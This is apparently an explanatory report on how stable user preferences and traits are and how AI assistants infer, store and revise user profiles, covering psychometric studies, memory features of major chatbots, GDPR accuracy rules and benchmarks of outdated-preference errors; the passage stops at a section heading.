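Here X is the smaller sum at which the person switches to waiting m months for the $50. The discount factor, δ, is the share of a reward's value that remains after each month of waiting. Present bias, β, applies only when the smaller sum is available today. Suppose someone is indifferent between $40 in six months and $50 in seven. Neither sum is available today, so β does not apply and δ is 40/50, or 0.8. If she is also indifferent between $32 today and $50 in a month, her β is 32/(0.8 × 50), also 0.8, which means she discounts more steeply when she could have the money now.

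The calculated values of β and δ were less stable than the choices behind them, correlating at .36 and .25 over the year. The calculation compares a few choices, so an error in any of them affects the result. A system that turns a user's behaviour into a "patience score" would have the same problem, so it would do better to keep a record of the choices too.

Group averages in Boston stayed the same from year to year. Changes in individuals' answers were unrelated to changes in income, unemployment or family size, so Meier and Sprenger thought they might be errors. Other studies have found that people's circumstances do affect their answers. Chuang and Schechter describe one that used weekly data from Mali, where people became more impatient after financial setbacks and more patient after gains. But someone who needs cash to pay the rent will take a smaller sum now even if her attitude to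 the future hasn't changed. Chuang and Schechter also describe a study in which low-income Americans were more eager for immediate money before payday than after it, but were no more impatient in choices that didn't involve money.

Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong (2026), in *Identifying Time Preference Shocks*, found a way to distinguish a change in preferences from a shortage of money. Both make people sound impatient in a survey, but people who care less about the future should spend more now, whereas people who are short of money should spend the same or less.

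They applied this to the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, using a Bank of Italy survey that had asked the same households about patience before and after it. They compared households that had felt the earthquake but whose homes were undamaged with households that hadn't felt it, including some at a similar distance from the epicentre. The households that had felt it gave more impatient answers. Those with enough savings to have a choice also spent 11% more on everyday goods and services, which suggests a real change in preferences. Both effects lasted about three years. Attitudes to risk also changed, but had returned to their earlier level by the second survey after the earthquake.

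Molnar and colleagues think stress was the cause, because the change was strongest among older and less healthy people. The earthquake may instead have made people expect to die sooner, but to explain an effect this large, a 40-year-old would have had to expect half as many remaining years. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs and preferences are hard to separate. Whatever the cause, the study is good evidence that a single event can change a preference for years, even though ordinary changes in work and family in Boston had no detectable effect.

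A score can also be stable without being useful. In *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control*, Arfer and Luhmann (2017) gave online workers several tests of patience. The scores were fairly consistent over a month but failed to predict how the workers behaved in matters of self-control. Ruth's patience with hypothetical dollars could stay the same for years and still be of little use to an assistant predicting whether she will stick to a savings plan.

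### Preferences that people form when asked

So far, we have assumed that questions measure, more or less accurately, preferences people already have. Slovic (1995) argued in *The construction of preference* that people often construct a preference while answering. The main evidence is preference reversals, in which people rank the same options differently when asked in two equivalent ways. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 10% chance of $80. Many people choose the first but demand a higher price to sell the second, because choosing draws attention to the probability of winning and pricing draws attention to the amount. If each person had a fixed ranking of the bets, both methods should reveal it.

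High retest correlations are compatible with Slovic's view, because people who construct an answer from whatever a question brings to mind will tend to give the same answer each time they are asked. The two views make different predictions about how consistently people answer different questions about the same thing, and the evidence on risk fits Slovic's view well. People rate their own willingness to take risks fairly consistently when asked again, but these ratings are almost unrelated to their choices between gambles. Another possible explanation is that the ratings and the gambles measure different things, each of which is stable and real.

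People probably work out more of their answer on the spot when they have no ready opinion. In the studies reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants saw the same moral dilemmas more than once and changed their answers most often on the controversial ones. Nothing had happened between the repetitions that would explain a change of mind. On each of three controversial dilemmas, people who changed their answers had also taken longer to respond than people who didn't. The longer times suggest that they were working the answer out each time, although this analysis was exploratory.

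By the same reasoning, Ruth's vegetarianism is unlikely to depend on how an assistant asks about it, because she has followed it at every meal for years. The entry "wants short answers" may depend on how the assistant asks. Ruth may say she prefers short answers in general, yet pick the longer of two actual answers about a drug's side effects. This could happen without her changing or making a mistake either time, because she may have no general preference about length for the assistant to discover.

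Her preference could also be stable but depend on the situation. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants classical methods in papers for one colleague and computational methods in papers for another. An assistant that stored a single preference would be wrong for one of the colleagues, and might treat each switch as a change in preference. The users in *CUPID* are simulated, so it isn't evidence of how common such preferences are, but most people can probably think of one of their own.

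Averaging old answers reduces noise only if they answer the same kind of question, since an average of what Ruth says about risk and what she does about it may describe neither. Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures of risk preference agreed best when they matched in both method and topic. To predict how Ruth will invest, an assistant should therefore rely mainly on her earlier investments, and less on her general description of herself or on her driving. It can do this only if the profile records the question or options she was given and what she was doing at the time. "Picked the two-line summary over the full page, on her phone, during a shift" takes up more space than "wants short answers", but it helps the assistant judge whether the preference applies when she is at home studying for an exam.

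## Telling a lasting trait from a passing state in what a user writes

One message is weak evidence of a user's lasting traits, because people behave very differently from one moment to the next. Their average behavior over many moments is highly repeatable, though. To tell whether a user is outgoing, an assistant would need many messages from different situations and a way of scoring them that isn't mostly noise. The main study that tried this with short online posts probably didn't have such a scoring method.

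### Single moments and averages

Psychologists argued for decades about whether traits help describe how people act. In 1968 Walter Mischel reviewed studies of the same people in different situations and found that behaviour in one situation correlated with behaviour in another at about .3 to .4 at most. The most talkative person at a party is often not the most talkative in a seminar. Some psychologists concluded that behaviour depends mainly on the situation.

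In the three studies of William Fleeson's *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions* (2001), people repeatedly rated their behaviour in everyday life over two to three weeks. The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every Big Five trait. A person's behaviour varied more over time than different people's averages varied from each other, and about as much as the person's emotions did. But people's averages in one week typically correlated at around .9 with their averages in another. Fleeson's 2004 review, *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, concluded that those who stressed situations were right about single moments and those who stressed traits were right about averages.

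How much a person varies is also fairly stable. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, people's average levels of neurotic, extraverted and open experiences correlated at .93 to .96 from one week to the next, and how much each person varied correlated at .67 to .82. Fleeson found that people whose extraversion varied a lot reacted more strongly to cues such as the time of day and the number of people around them. So "outgoing with friends, quiet after a shift" could be a lasting fact about Ruth, even though each mood passes.

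### Trait, state and error

Latent state-trait theory, a statistical framework from the 1990s, splits each observation into three parts:

observed score = trait + state + error

Here the trait is the person's long-run level, and the state is a real departure from it. If Ruth's long-run extraversion is 4.0 but she is tired and behaves like a 2.5, her state is −1.5. If the assistant scores her message as a 2.0, the remaining −0.5 is error.

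The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of all the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between people:

ICC = trait variance / (trait variance + state variance + error variance)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance that comes from the trait, and it is also the correlation to expect between two single observations of the same people at randomly chosen moments. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites ICCs of .18 to .33 for people's momentary ratings of their own Big Five behaviour, so about a fifth to a third of the variance comes from the trait. The older adults had higher ICCs for behaviour, from .31 to .55.

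An ICC this low is compatible with Fleeson's correlation of .9, because averaging cancels out much of the state and the error. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n observations:

reliability of the average = n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

Someone who rates herself five times a day produces 35 ratings in a week. With an ICC between .18 and .33, the weekly average has a reliability between .88 and .95, so two weekly averages should correlate at about .9, which matches what Fleeson found.

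Researchers can't separate state from error in the remaining variance using a low ICC alone. They also need two independent measurements of the same moment. If Ruth rates herself as quiet at lunch and a colleague at the same table agrees, she probably was quiet. If the two ratings are unrelated, at least one of them is mostly error.

### The Chameleon study

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tried to separate trait from state in text. Their dataset, Chameleon, has three Reddit posts from each of 1,667 users, each post from a different forum. The median post is 186 words long. The researchers scored every post on 26 dimensions: the Big Five, Schwartz's ten values, five aspects of motivation and six kinds of risk-taking.

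Two methods extracted information from each post. One counted words using dictionaries of emotional and social terms, and the other had the language model GPT-4o pick out revealing phrases and interpret them. GPT-4o then used each method's results to answer 171 questionnaire items as if it were the post's author. A post about a break-up therefore received a score for gambling, even if nothing in it was relevant to gambling.

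The average ICC was .26 for the dictionary method, .28 for the language-model method and .27 for the two combined. Harry and colleagues concluded that "state beats trait", with 72% to 74% of the variance within people.

That conclusion holds only if most of the within-person variance is state rather than error, and the study's own comparison of its two methods is evidence against this. Both methods scored the same posts, but their scores for the same dimension correlated at only .06 on average. If the methods measure the same thing and their errors are independent, this correlation should equal the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so at least one method is nearly all noise. If one had a reliability of .60, the other's would be about .006. The methods may instead measure different things under the same name, but then it is unclear which of them, if either, measures the user's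 state.

Harry and colleagues offer several arguments against noise:

- The ICCs were very similar across all 26 dimensions, whereas noise should have made them more variable.
- Both methods gave similar ICCs.
- Scores differed between forums in the expected ways. Posts in forums about depression and suicide scored higher on neuroticism, for instance, and posts about personal finance scored higher on security and achievement.
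- The two methods agreed on the overall shape of a post's profile. Across the 26 scores for each post, the average correlation was .71. They attribute the low agreement on single dimensions to differences in calibration.

The first two arguments fail because noise would have produced nearly the same ICCs. If all the scores were random, some users' averages would still be higher than others' by chance, and with only three posts per user, the variance of these averages would be a third of the variance of single scores. Counting that variance as a real difference between people gives an ICC of (1/3)/(1/3 + 1), or .25, on every dimension and with both methods. The combined scores had ICCs from .25 to .30. Harry and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that three posts per user inflate the between-person share, and call 26% "likely an upper bound".

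Two of the researchers, Harry and Feng, later corrected the estimate in *Personas Are Not People* (2026). They put the average ICC for the Big Five in Chameleon at .013, which means about 1% of the variance is between people. Correcting the published figures for all 26 dimensions for the same inflation gives about 4% on average and 9% at most. These shares are far below the 18% to 33% found in studies where people rated their own behaviour. Reddit users' personalities are unlikely to differ so much less than other people's, so the low shares probably reflect much more error in the scores, not stronger support for "state beats trait".

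Calibration doesn't explain the disagreement between methods either, because a correlation doesn't change when one method gives higher or more widely spread scores than the other. The .71 correlation for whole profiles may reflect what most posts have in common, just as two strangers' value rankings are usually somewhat similar. The researchers could test this by correlating one user's profile from the first method with a different user's profile from the second.

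The differences between forums are better evidence that the scores contain some information. But averages over dozens of posts can differ even when each score is nearly all noise. A post about savings may also score high on security because of its topic, whatever the writer's state. When Harry and colleagues subtracted each forum's average from the scores, the mean ICC changed only from .273 to .266. They concluded that writing styles in different forums hadn't caused the low ICCs. But the small change also implies that the forum, which is how the study defines context, can't explain much of the within-person variance.

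They also sorted the posts into six psychological types, and only 5.3% of users had all three posts in the same type. Assigning posts at random would give 2.8% if the types were equally common and more if they weren't, so this result is also close to chance.

Everyday behaviour probably varies more within people than between them, but the evidence for this comes from studies like Fleeson's, and Chameleon's scores are too noisy to add much to it.

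The title of the Chameleon paper also calls language models "state-blind". Harry and colleagues gave GPT-4o and two smaller models a psychological profile along with a question, and found that the models' answers differed little between six profiles. But they told the models to answer as the person described, which tests how well a model plays a role. A model that does this badly could still comfort an anxious user.

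Another experiment, closer to how assistants work, gave a user profile to reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. When the profile described the user as distressed, one model scored the same answers 0.76 SD higher and another scored them 1.12 SD lower. If developers include inferred states in training, the effect may depend heavily on which reward model they choose.

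### How many messages are enough

The Spearman–Brown formula also gives the number of observations needed to reach a chosen reliability. The table shows how much that number depends on the ICC of a single observation.

| Kind of observation | ICC | Number needed for a reliability of .50 | Number needed for a reliability of .80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary self-rating, highest ICC | .33 | 2 | 8 |
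| Reddit post, as first published | .27 | 3 | 11 |
| Momentary self-rating, lowest ICC | .18 | 5 | 18 |
| Reddit post, all 26 dimensions, roughly corrected | .04 | 24 | 96 |
| Reddit post, Big Five, corrected | .013 | 76 | about 300 |

Matching a good personality questionnaire would take eleven posts based on the published ICC, but about 300 based on the corrected ICC for the Big Five.

Even 300 may not be enough, because the formula assumes that posts have nothing in common except their author's trait. Ten messages from one bad night share the same state, so they are much weaker evidence of the trait than ten messages from different weeks. Spreading the messages over a longer period helps, but the trait itself may change if collecting them takes years.

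Messages to an assistant are also an unusual sample of someone's behaviour. People in Fleeson's studies gave ratings throughout their daily lives, whereas Ruth may write to her assistant mostly when she is alone and has a problem to solve. An average over thousands of her messages could very reliably measure how she acts in those moments and still make her look less sociable and more anxious than she usually is.

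An average score can also be consistent because the scoring makes the same mistake every time. If a system treats long, tidy sentences as a sign of conscientiousness, a disorganised user who writes this way will score high in every conversation. More messages would only increase the system's confidence in the wrong score, so scores should be checked against other evidence.

### Scores from chats compared with questionnaires

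Researchers usually check a model's scores against the user's own answers to a questionnaire. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a language model interviewed participants and estimated their Big Five scores. These estimates correlated with scores from a 50-item questionnaire at .38 to .58, depending on the trait. The paper compares this with correlations of .25 to .40 in earlier work by Piastra and Catellani, who had ChatGPT-4 infer traits from existing text. A likely reason for the improvement is that an interviewer can follow up on ambiguous answers, though the studies may differ in other ways too.

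At a correlation of .5, a chat score accounts for only a quarter of the variance in questionnaire scores. The chat score is useful if nothing else is known about the user, but it is too imprecise to replace a questionnaire she has already filled in.

For conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism, the two methods also gave statistically equivalent scores, which means only that their averages were close. Scores for agreeableness and extraversion differed significantly, yet participants rated the two methods as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. A user's acceptance of an assistant's description of her is therefore weak evidence that the description is correct.

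Some systems require far more precise trait scores than one message can support. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a model to look for signs of stable traits in a single conversation response and score all five traits to the nearest half point. The required output format has no option for "not enough evidence".

A match with a questionnaire also doesn't show that a chat score would be similar several months later. If Ruth is having a bad week, she may sound anxious in a chat and describe herself as anxious on a questionnaire that week. The two scores would agree partly because her bad week affected both. Comparing a chat with a questionnaire from six months earlier would be a harder test, since most passing moods would not affect both.

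Collecting many messages in a short period, and again later, would be better still. Shryock, Condon and Weston used this kind of design for emotions in *The stability of intraindividual means and standard deviations of affect*, to test how the number of reports affects stability over a week and over a year. If message scores varied within a week but had the same average a year later, the variation would point to passing states or noise, while a change in the average would point to a more lasting change.

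*StreamProfileBench* (Wang, Duan et al., 2026) followed more than 7,000 users of five Chinese platforms over 30 days and found that the specific interests people tagged in their posts changed far more than the broad topics they wrote about. So an assistant can probably keep "interested in cooking" for longer than "looking for sourdough recipes".

### The limit set by people's own consistency

A model can't always predict a person's answer correctly if that answer changes. Researchers therefore often compare a model's accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers. Harry and Feng describe the best-known example, by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each. A language model used each transcript to predict that person's survey answers. On General Social Survey questions whose answers the model hadn't been given, its accuracy was 83% of the participants'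 consistency between two sittings.

The 83% is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. If participants gave the same answer both times on 80% of questions, the model would have been right on about 66%. Some of those would be easy to guess without an interview, because most people answer them the same way as each other.

A model can also predict a person's answer better than their own previous answer does. Suppose that whenever someone asks Ruth whether she would take an extra shift, she has an 80% chance of saying yes, depending on how tired she is. Two of her answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. A score of 100% on this measure would mean that the model predicts her answers only as well as one previous answer does, so a perfect model could score higher.

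For continuous scores, the highest possible correlation between a prediction and a new observation is the square root of the observation's reliability. With an ICC of .25, even an assistant that knew Ruth's exact long-run level of extraversion could predict her behaviour at a random moment with a correlation of only .5. To do better, it would have to know something about the moment, such as whether she has just finished a night shift.

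The time between the two sittings also matters, since a model that does well against a retest after a short gap may still predict poorly from an old interview.

### Whether a fixed profile can capture responses to situations

Surveys like the one Park and colleagues used test whether a model can reproduce what people say about themselves. Harry and Feng ask whether it can also reproduce how each person changes between situations. They focus on simulated populations, in which language models play thousands of invented or real people so that companies and researchers can try out a product or message. Each simulated person has a persona, a written profile that stays the same in every situation.

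To see what a persona might miss, suppose we rate how talkative Ruth and Tom are in two places, from 1 to 5.

| | At work | At a party | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Tom | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Ruth and Tom are equally talkative on average, and the average is also the same in both places. They differ in how they respond to the situation. Harry and Feng isolate this difference by subtracting the person's average and the situation's average from a score, then adding back the overall average. For Ruth at work, that gives 4 − 3 − 3 + 3 = 1.

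They then divide this remainder in two. One part is typical of people like Ruth, since nurses in general may be more talkative at work. The other part is specific to her, and their proof is about this part. It has two main assumptions:

- The persona contains no information about the person-specific part beyond the person's general type and demographics.
- The situations in which we observe the person contain no such information either.

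A simulation with a fixed persona depends only on the persona, the situation and random variation in the model's output. If none of these carries information about Ruth's specific response, the simulation can't correlate with that response. The proof also needs a technical condition on how the persona and the situation are related. A larger language model wouldn't help, because it would have no more information about Ruth.

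The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on the first assumption. Harry and Feng say that no persona, however detailed, can capture person-specific responses. Yet a persona could contain the sentence "talkative at work, quiet at parties", which never changes and describes exactly the pattern in the table. Harry and Feng acknowledge that a persona built from someone's behaviour in several situations would break the assumption, and that interview transcripts might do so by accident. An assistant's notes often come from many situations, so the proof is no reason to think they can't capture such patterns.

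They also show what happens when the assumptions hold only approximately. If the persona and the situation together leak an amount of information ε about the person-specific part, the covariance between the simulation and that part can be at most:

4M² × √(ε/2)

Harry and Feng conclude that a small leak allows only a small correlation. But the covariance can never exceed M², where M is the largest possible size of the two quantities, and their formula already reaches M² when ε is 1/8, or about 0.18 bits. That is less than a fifth of the information in one coin toss, so the bound may rule out nothing for a detailed persona.

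Harry and Feng's alternative, a "person-in-context" design, stores a set of identities for each person, such as parent or employee, and selects one to suit the situation before the model responds. But the stored set is fixed too, and the selection depends only on stored information and the situation. By their own definitions, the whole set could count as a detailed persona, in which case the proof would also apply to their design. To capture Ruth's pattern, either design needs a record of how she behaves in different situations. Choosing an identity first may still help a model use that information.

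Harry and Feng used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to test whether either design could reproduce the Chameleon users' real between-person share of variance, about 1%. With fixed personas, 91% of the variance was between people, or 80% when the model was also told which forum it was posting in. The person-in-context design averaged 28%, although a negative estimate for neuroticism pulled that average down. This lower share is weak evidence of a better design, because the real share is so low largely due to noise in the scores. Random scores would have come closer to it than any of the three results.

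All three versions failed on the person-specific part. Their average correlations with the real users' responses were .026, .025 and .004, and the test couldn't reliably detect correlations below about .04. Because the real scores are noisy, even a perfect simulation's correlation would have been far below 1. The result fits the proof's prediction for fixed personas, but it would also be expected if the Chameleon scores contained almost no person-specific information.

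The second test used a published survey of 829 Black American adults, each of whom had seen one of four advertisements for a clinical trial. Compared with people who were neutral about the healthcare system, both those who trusted it and those who distrusted it responded less favourably to an advertisement about blood pressure. This pattern covered six reported effects, all negative, though not all were statistically significant. The person-in-context design reproduced the general effect of trust, but got the direction of only two of the six right. A fixed persona got five right. When the researchers added one neutral sentence naming the advertisement's theme, it got none right.

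Each respondent saw only one advertisement, so this test can't show whether any design captures how a particular person changes between situations. It does show that a simulated person can be very sensitive to wording. If one neutral sentence can reverse the results, a change in an assistant's answers after an edit to the user's profile is poor evidence that the edit was accurate.

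## How assistants revise a stored profile and how often they miss a change

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all update what they store about their users and let users correct it. Language models handle a change best when the user states it outright. If the user only mentions something that implies a change, such as a new job, models often keep using the old information. The rate is hard to estimate because the most detailed test uses invented users and deliberately difficult questions. Memory systems also record changes that never happened.

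### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini handle old memories

ChatGPT has two forms of memory, which handle outdated details differently. The older one, which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* calls the legacy experience, is a list of separate details that the user asked ChatGPT to remember or that it selected as useful. OpenAI keeps these details until the user deletes them. The newer form continually updates a broader summary of the user, so details can change or drop out without the user doing anything. If a user stopped being vegetarian last year, the older list will still include "vegetarian" unless she removed it, while the summary may or may not reflect the change.

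Some users don't want a profile that revises itself. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one person wrote that they had used the saved list as a "lightweight configuration layer" and found the switch to a summary very disruptive. It can be unclear whether an entry such as "Wants short answers" describes the user, and should change when they do, or is an instruction that should stand until they withdraw it.

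Claude stores its memory as a set of topics, which it adds to during a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation takes this into account. An older version, which a few organisations still use, rewrites a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. This protects privacy, but it can also leave out the reason several other preferences have changed, such as a diagnosis or a loss of faith.

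Gemini users can save, edit and delete instructions such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes", according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Gemini also writes a memory summary that eligible users can review and change.

Deleting a conversation often leaves behind what the assistant learned from it. In ChatGPT, deleting either a chat or the memory saved from it leaves the other in place. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact completely to delete both, along with any mention of it in the summary, files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT refer to the fact less. Claude also keeps memories after users delete the chats that produced them.

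Some organisations that use Claude limit how long it keeps chats, and the limit can also apply to memories. Anthropic then deletes any memory that hasn't been updated within that period. But the time since a memory's last update is a poor guide to whether it is still true. A correct memory of where Ruth trained would expire because it never needed changing. An outdated memory about her job could survive because Claude had recently added a detail to it.

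Users can also carry a profile from one company's assistant to another's. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains that Gemini supplies a prompt, which the user pastes into the other assistant before copying the reply back to Gemini. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reports that Google has since brought this tool to Europe. Unless the reply includes dates, a two-year-old note will look new. Corrections made later in the old assistant won't reach Gemini's copy.

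All three companies rely heavily on users to spot outdated memories. OpenAI invites users to tell ChatGPT when something is wrong or out of date. It also says that memory can change as the user's context changes, but doesn't explain how ChatGPT decides that an old detail no longer applies. Users can't check everything, because the summary they see leaves out some of what ChatGPT can draw on. They are also likely to overlook gradual changes in themselves, so they may not correct the details that most need it.

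A journalist's experience suggests how revising a stored profile can go wrong. In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, Grush (2026) describes setting up a pretend share portfolio and saying it was just for fun. Almost six months later, the assistant reported how much one of the pretend shares had gained. Grush also warns that a new instruction may be added to an old one instead of replacing it, so that the assistant switches between the two. These are one person's observations, and the pretend shares were never a fact about the user.

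ChatGPT's memory improved between 2025 and 2026 in OpenAI's own tests, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, which still leaves about a quarter of the long-term cases wrong.

### What European law requires

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data, including stored user profiles, accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, even if no one complains. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement of their own.

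Under Article 5, whether data is accurate depends on its purpose. If Ruth said in December 2024 that she was vegetarian but now eats meat, a dated record of her statement is still accurate, but the label "vegetarian" is inaccurate as a basis for suggesting recipes. The regulation doesn't specify how often a company must check, and words such as "necessary" and "reasonable" leave much of that question to regulators and courts.

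Inferred traits fall under the same rules, because personal data means any information about an identifiable person. The EU's data protection authorities said in their profiling guidelines, revised in 2018, that the right to correction covers the resulting profile or score as well as the data behind it. But they also said that if a computer system places a patient in a group at high risk of heart disease and he never develops it, the entry isn't necessarily inaccurate, because it only expresses a probability. He can still add a statement to it.

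By that reasoning, Ruth could challenge the statement "Ruth is outgoing", but she would find it much harder to disprove "Ruth's messages suggest that she is probably more outgoing than average". A questionnaire score and a chat-based estimate can also differ even if both are reasonable, so it is unclear what evidence would settle the matter. For traits, then, the right to add a statement may be more useful than the right to a correction.

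Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) tells users that laws such as the GDPR may give them the right to ask Google to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's responses. They can send a request from the menu below a response or through the help centre. This works for errors that users can see, but it is of little use if an outdated trait score has made every answer slightly more cautious, because no single response contains a false statement about the user.

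### Adding, overwriting and retiring notes

Memory systems differ in how they handle an old note when they receive new information. The table shows three designs, using the example of Ruth mentioning that she eats meat again.

| Design | What the profile then contains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only | "Vegetarian" and "eats meat", as separate notes | The system retrieves the old note |
| Overwriting | "Eats meat" | A mistaken update destroys a correct note |
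| Retiring | "Eats meat", plus "vegetarian" marked as replaced | The system retires notes that are still true |

*MoM* (2026) gives an example of how append-only memory fails. A runner tells an assistant that their best five-kilometre time is 27:12, and months later mentions 25:50 in passing. When the runner asks for their best time, the system typically retrieves 27:12, because the earlier message states it directly and so matches the question better.

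Overwriting solves that problem but makes errors hard to undo. In another example from *MoM*, an assistant records a client's budget as $30,000 and then reads that it has risen to $50,000. A week later, the user explains that the increase was a mistake. The assistant can restore the original figure only if it retired that figure instead of overwriting it and recorded that the $50,000 figure had replaced it.

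Repeated rewriting can also lose information that nobody meant to change. *AMBER* (2026) studied agents that browse the web, some of which rewrote their memory at each step. After a website rejected an action, the rewritten memory still contained the error message two steps later in only 26% of cases, and five steps later in under 1%. The agents that rewrote their memory repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to their notes. A user profile changes more slowly than a browsing session, but a model that rewrites a profile every day for two years does so hundreds of times.

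Retiring old notes seems to combine the advantages of the other two designs, provided the system retires the right ones. In a test in *TASK Memory* (2026), researchers stored 100 memories and then revised 50 of them. Without any retiring, the small model Qwen3-8B gave the current value for 33% of the revised facts and the outdated value for 53%. When the model judged which memories to retire, those figures were 79% and 9%.

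With a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, retiring memories eliminated outdated answers but also reduced correct answers from 70% to 59%. The same drop occurred when the researchers told the system exactly which memories to retire, so retiring the wrong ones doesn't explain it. *StaleBench* (2026) found a similar pattern with a memory library that used a larger model to write its notes. Only 3% of answers were outdated, but 37% gave neither the old value nor the current one. A developer who counts only outdated answers could make a system worse without noticing.

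A crude rule for retiring memories can retire many that are still valid. One version in *TASK Memory* used each memory's address in the store and didn't have a model judge whether two memories really conflicted. When all the memories were about the same subject, it wrongly retired 47% of them. A user profile is similar because every line is about one person. "Prefers quiet evenings" and "went to a party on Saturday" both concern Ruth's social life, but going to the party doesn't mean the preference should be retired.

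Systems that keep retired notes also have to decide whether to show them to the model. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared two ways of storing a history of changes. A system that stored each version as a separate dated entry answered 72 of 81 questions correctly, while one that described the history in ordinary prose answered 79. The difference is small, but the paper plausibly attributes it to the versioned system showing the model outdated values along with current ones.

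Experiments with clearly stated updates support this explanation. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, updated the same item several times, such as a meal preference that goes from gluten-free to Mediterranean, and then asked models for the current value. In one experiment, 331 of the 333 wrong answers from the small model Qwen2.5-7B were earlier values of the same item. The model made almost no errors on texts of the same length without the updates, so length alone wasn't the cause.

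Even when the model answered with an old value, its internal activations usually still contained the current one, which Guo and colleagues could identify with a simple classifier. The old values had received more of the model's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs different parts of the text. Labelling an old value as outdated didn't fully solve the problem. When the researchers moved a mention that was explicitly about the past closer to the question, Qwen's rate of outdated answers rose from 15% to 37%, while GPT-4o gave none in either case. For weaker models at least, it seems best to keep outdated notes in storage but leave them out of the prompt unless the question is about the past.

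Stronger models make this error only when they have much more to track. With 256 earlier values in the text, GPT-4o returned an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. More recent models failed most questions that required them to work out the current state from a log of 2,048 warehouse or software operations. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. People change their diets far fewer than 256 times, so a current model should have little trouble with a stated change in preference, as long as the prompt includes it.

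### Changes that follow from life events

Users often don't say that a preference has changed. Ruth might tell her assistant that she has moved to day shifts without adding that she would now like suggestions for evenings out. Li and colleagues designed HorizonBench to test whether models infer such changes. They call it a belief-update failure when a model answers with a preference that no longer holds. The model can recall what the user once said but doesn't infer that it is no longer true.

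The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 invented users. Each user has a six-month history of conversations, averaging about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens. Software assigns each user preferences, then changes some of them after a life event. A language model writes a conversation in which the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. Later conversations may reflect the new preference, for example in how the user reacts to a reply.

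In one history, a restaurant owner asks for comfort after a break-up and likes replies that use stories and imagery. Over the next two months, her restaurant has a fire, she wins a heritage award, and her preference shifts to step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks the assistant for a "confidence jolt". The model must choose among five replies, each in a different style. The correct one gives her three steps for the next day. Another tells a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall, which would have suited her in September, before her preference changed.

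Whenever a question asks about a changed preference and the history contains the old one, one of the four wrong options reflects the old preference. This lets researchers distinguish outdated answers from other errors. If wrong answers were spread evenly over these options, 25% of them would be outdated.

### Why the scores are low

Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, with 52.8% correct. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing. The scores depend on how Li and colleagues selected the questions, so they don't mean that assistants misread real users half the time or more.

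The benchmark started with 45,006 questions, which five models each answered without seeing the conversation history. A question stayed in only if all five got it wrong. If the models had been guessing at random, independently of each other, about a third of the questions would have survived (0.8⁵ = 0.33), but only 9.4% did. So the models could often pick the correct reply without knowing anything about the user's past, presumably because it was a good reply for almost anyone.

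The filter removes those easy questions and keeps the ones where the correct reply looks unappealing to someone who doesn't know the user. A model that picks the reply that seems best in general will then do worse than chance. When Li and colleagues required only three of the five models to fail, average accuracy rose by 12 points. Four of the five filter models were also among the 25 in the main test, which puts them at a disadvantage and makes rankings of the models unreliable.

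On average, the 25 models in the benchmark answered 25.1% of questions correctly when a preference had changed and 27.9% when it hadn't. The gap is 2.7 points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 4.2. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences, so the effect is probably real, but it is small, at about one extra error in every 37 questions. Most of the errors would have happened without any change, because the models were nearly as bad at applying unchanged preferences.

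The wrong answers support a similar conclusion. Models chose the outdated reply in 29.2% of their errors, compared with the expected 25%. They got about three quarters of the questions on changed preferences wrong, so the difference amounts to roughly three extra outdated answers per hundred questions. Even that estimate assumes that a model that hadn't read the history would be no more likely to choose the outdated reply than any other wrong one.

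The benchmark may also understate the problem, because real assistants write their own replies instead of choosing from five. Guo and colleagues compared the two formats on a different test of changing preferences. Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate in both, but outdated preferences accounted for 82% of its errors when it wrote freely and only 29% when it chose from a list. Whether larger models show the same difference is unknown.

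### Finding the evidence and drawing the inference

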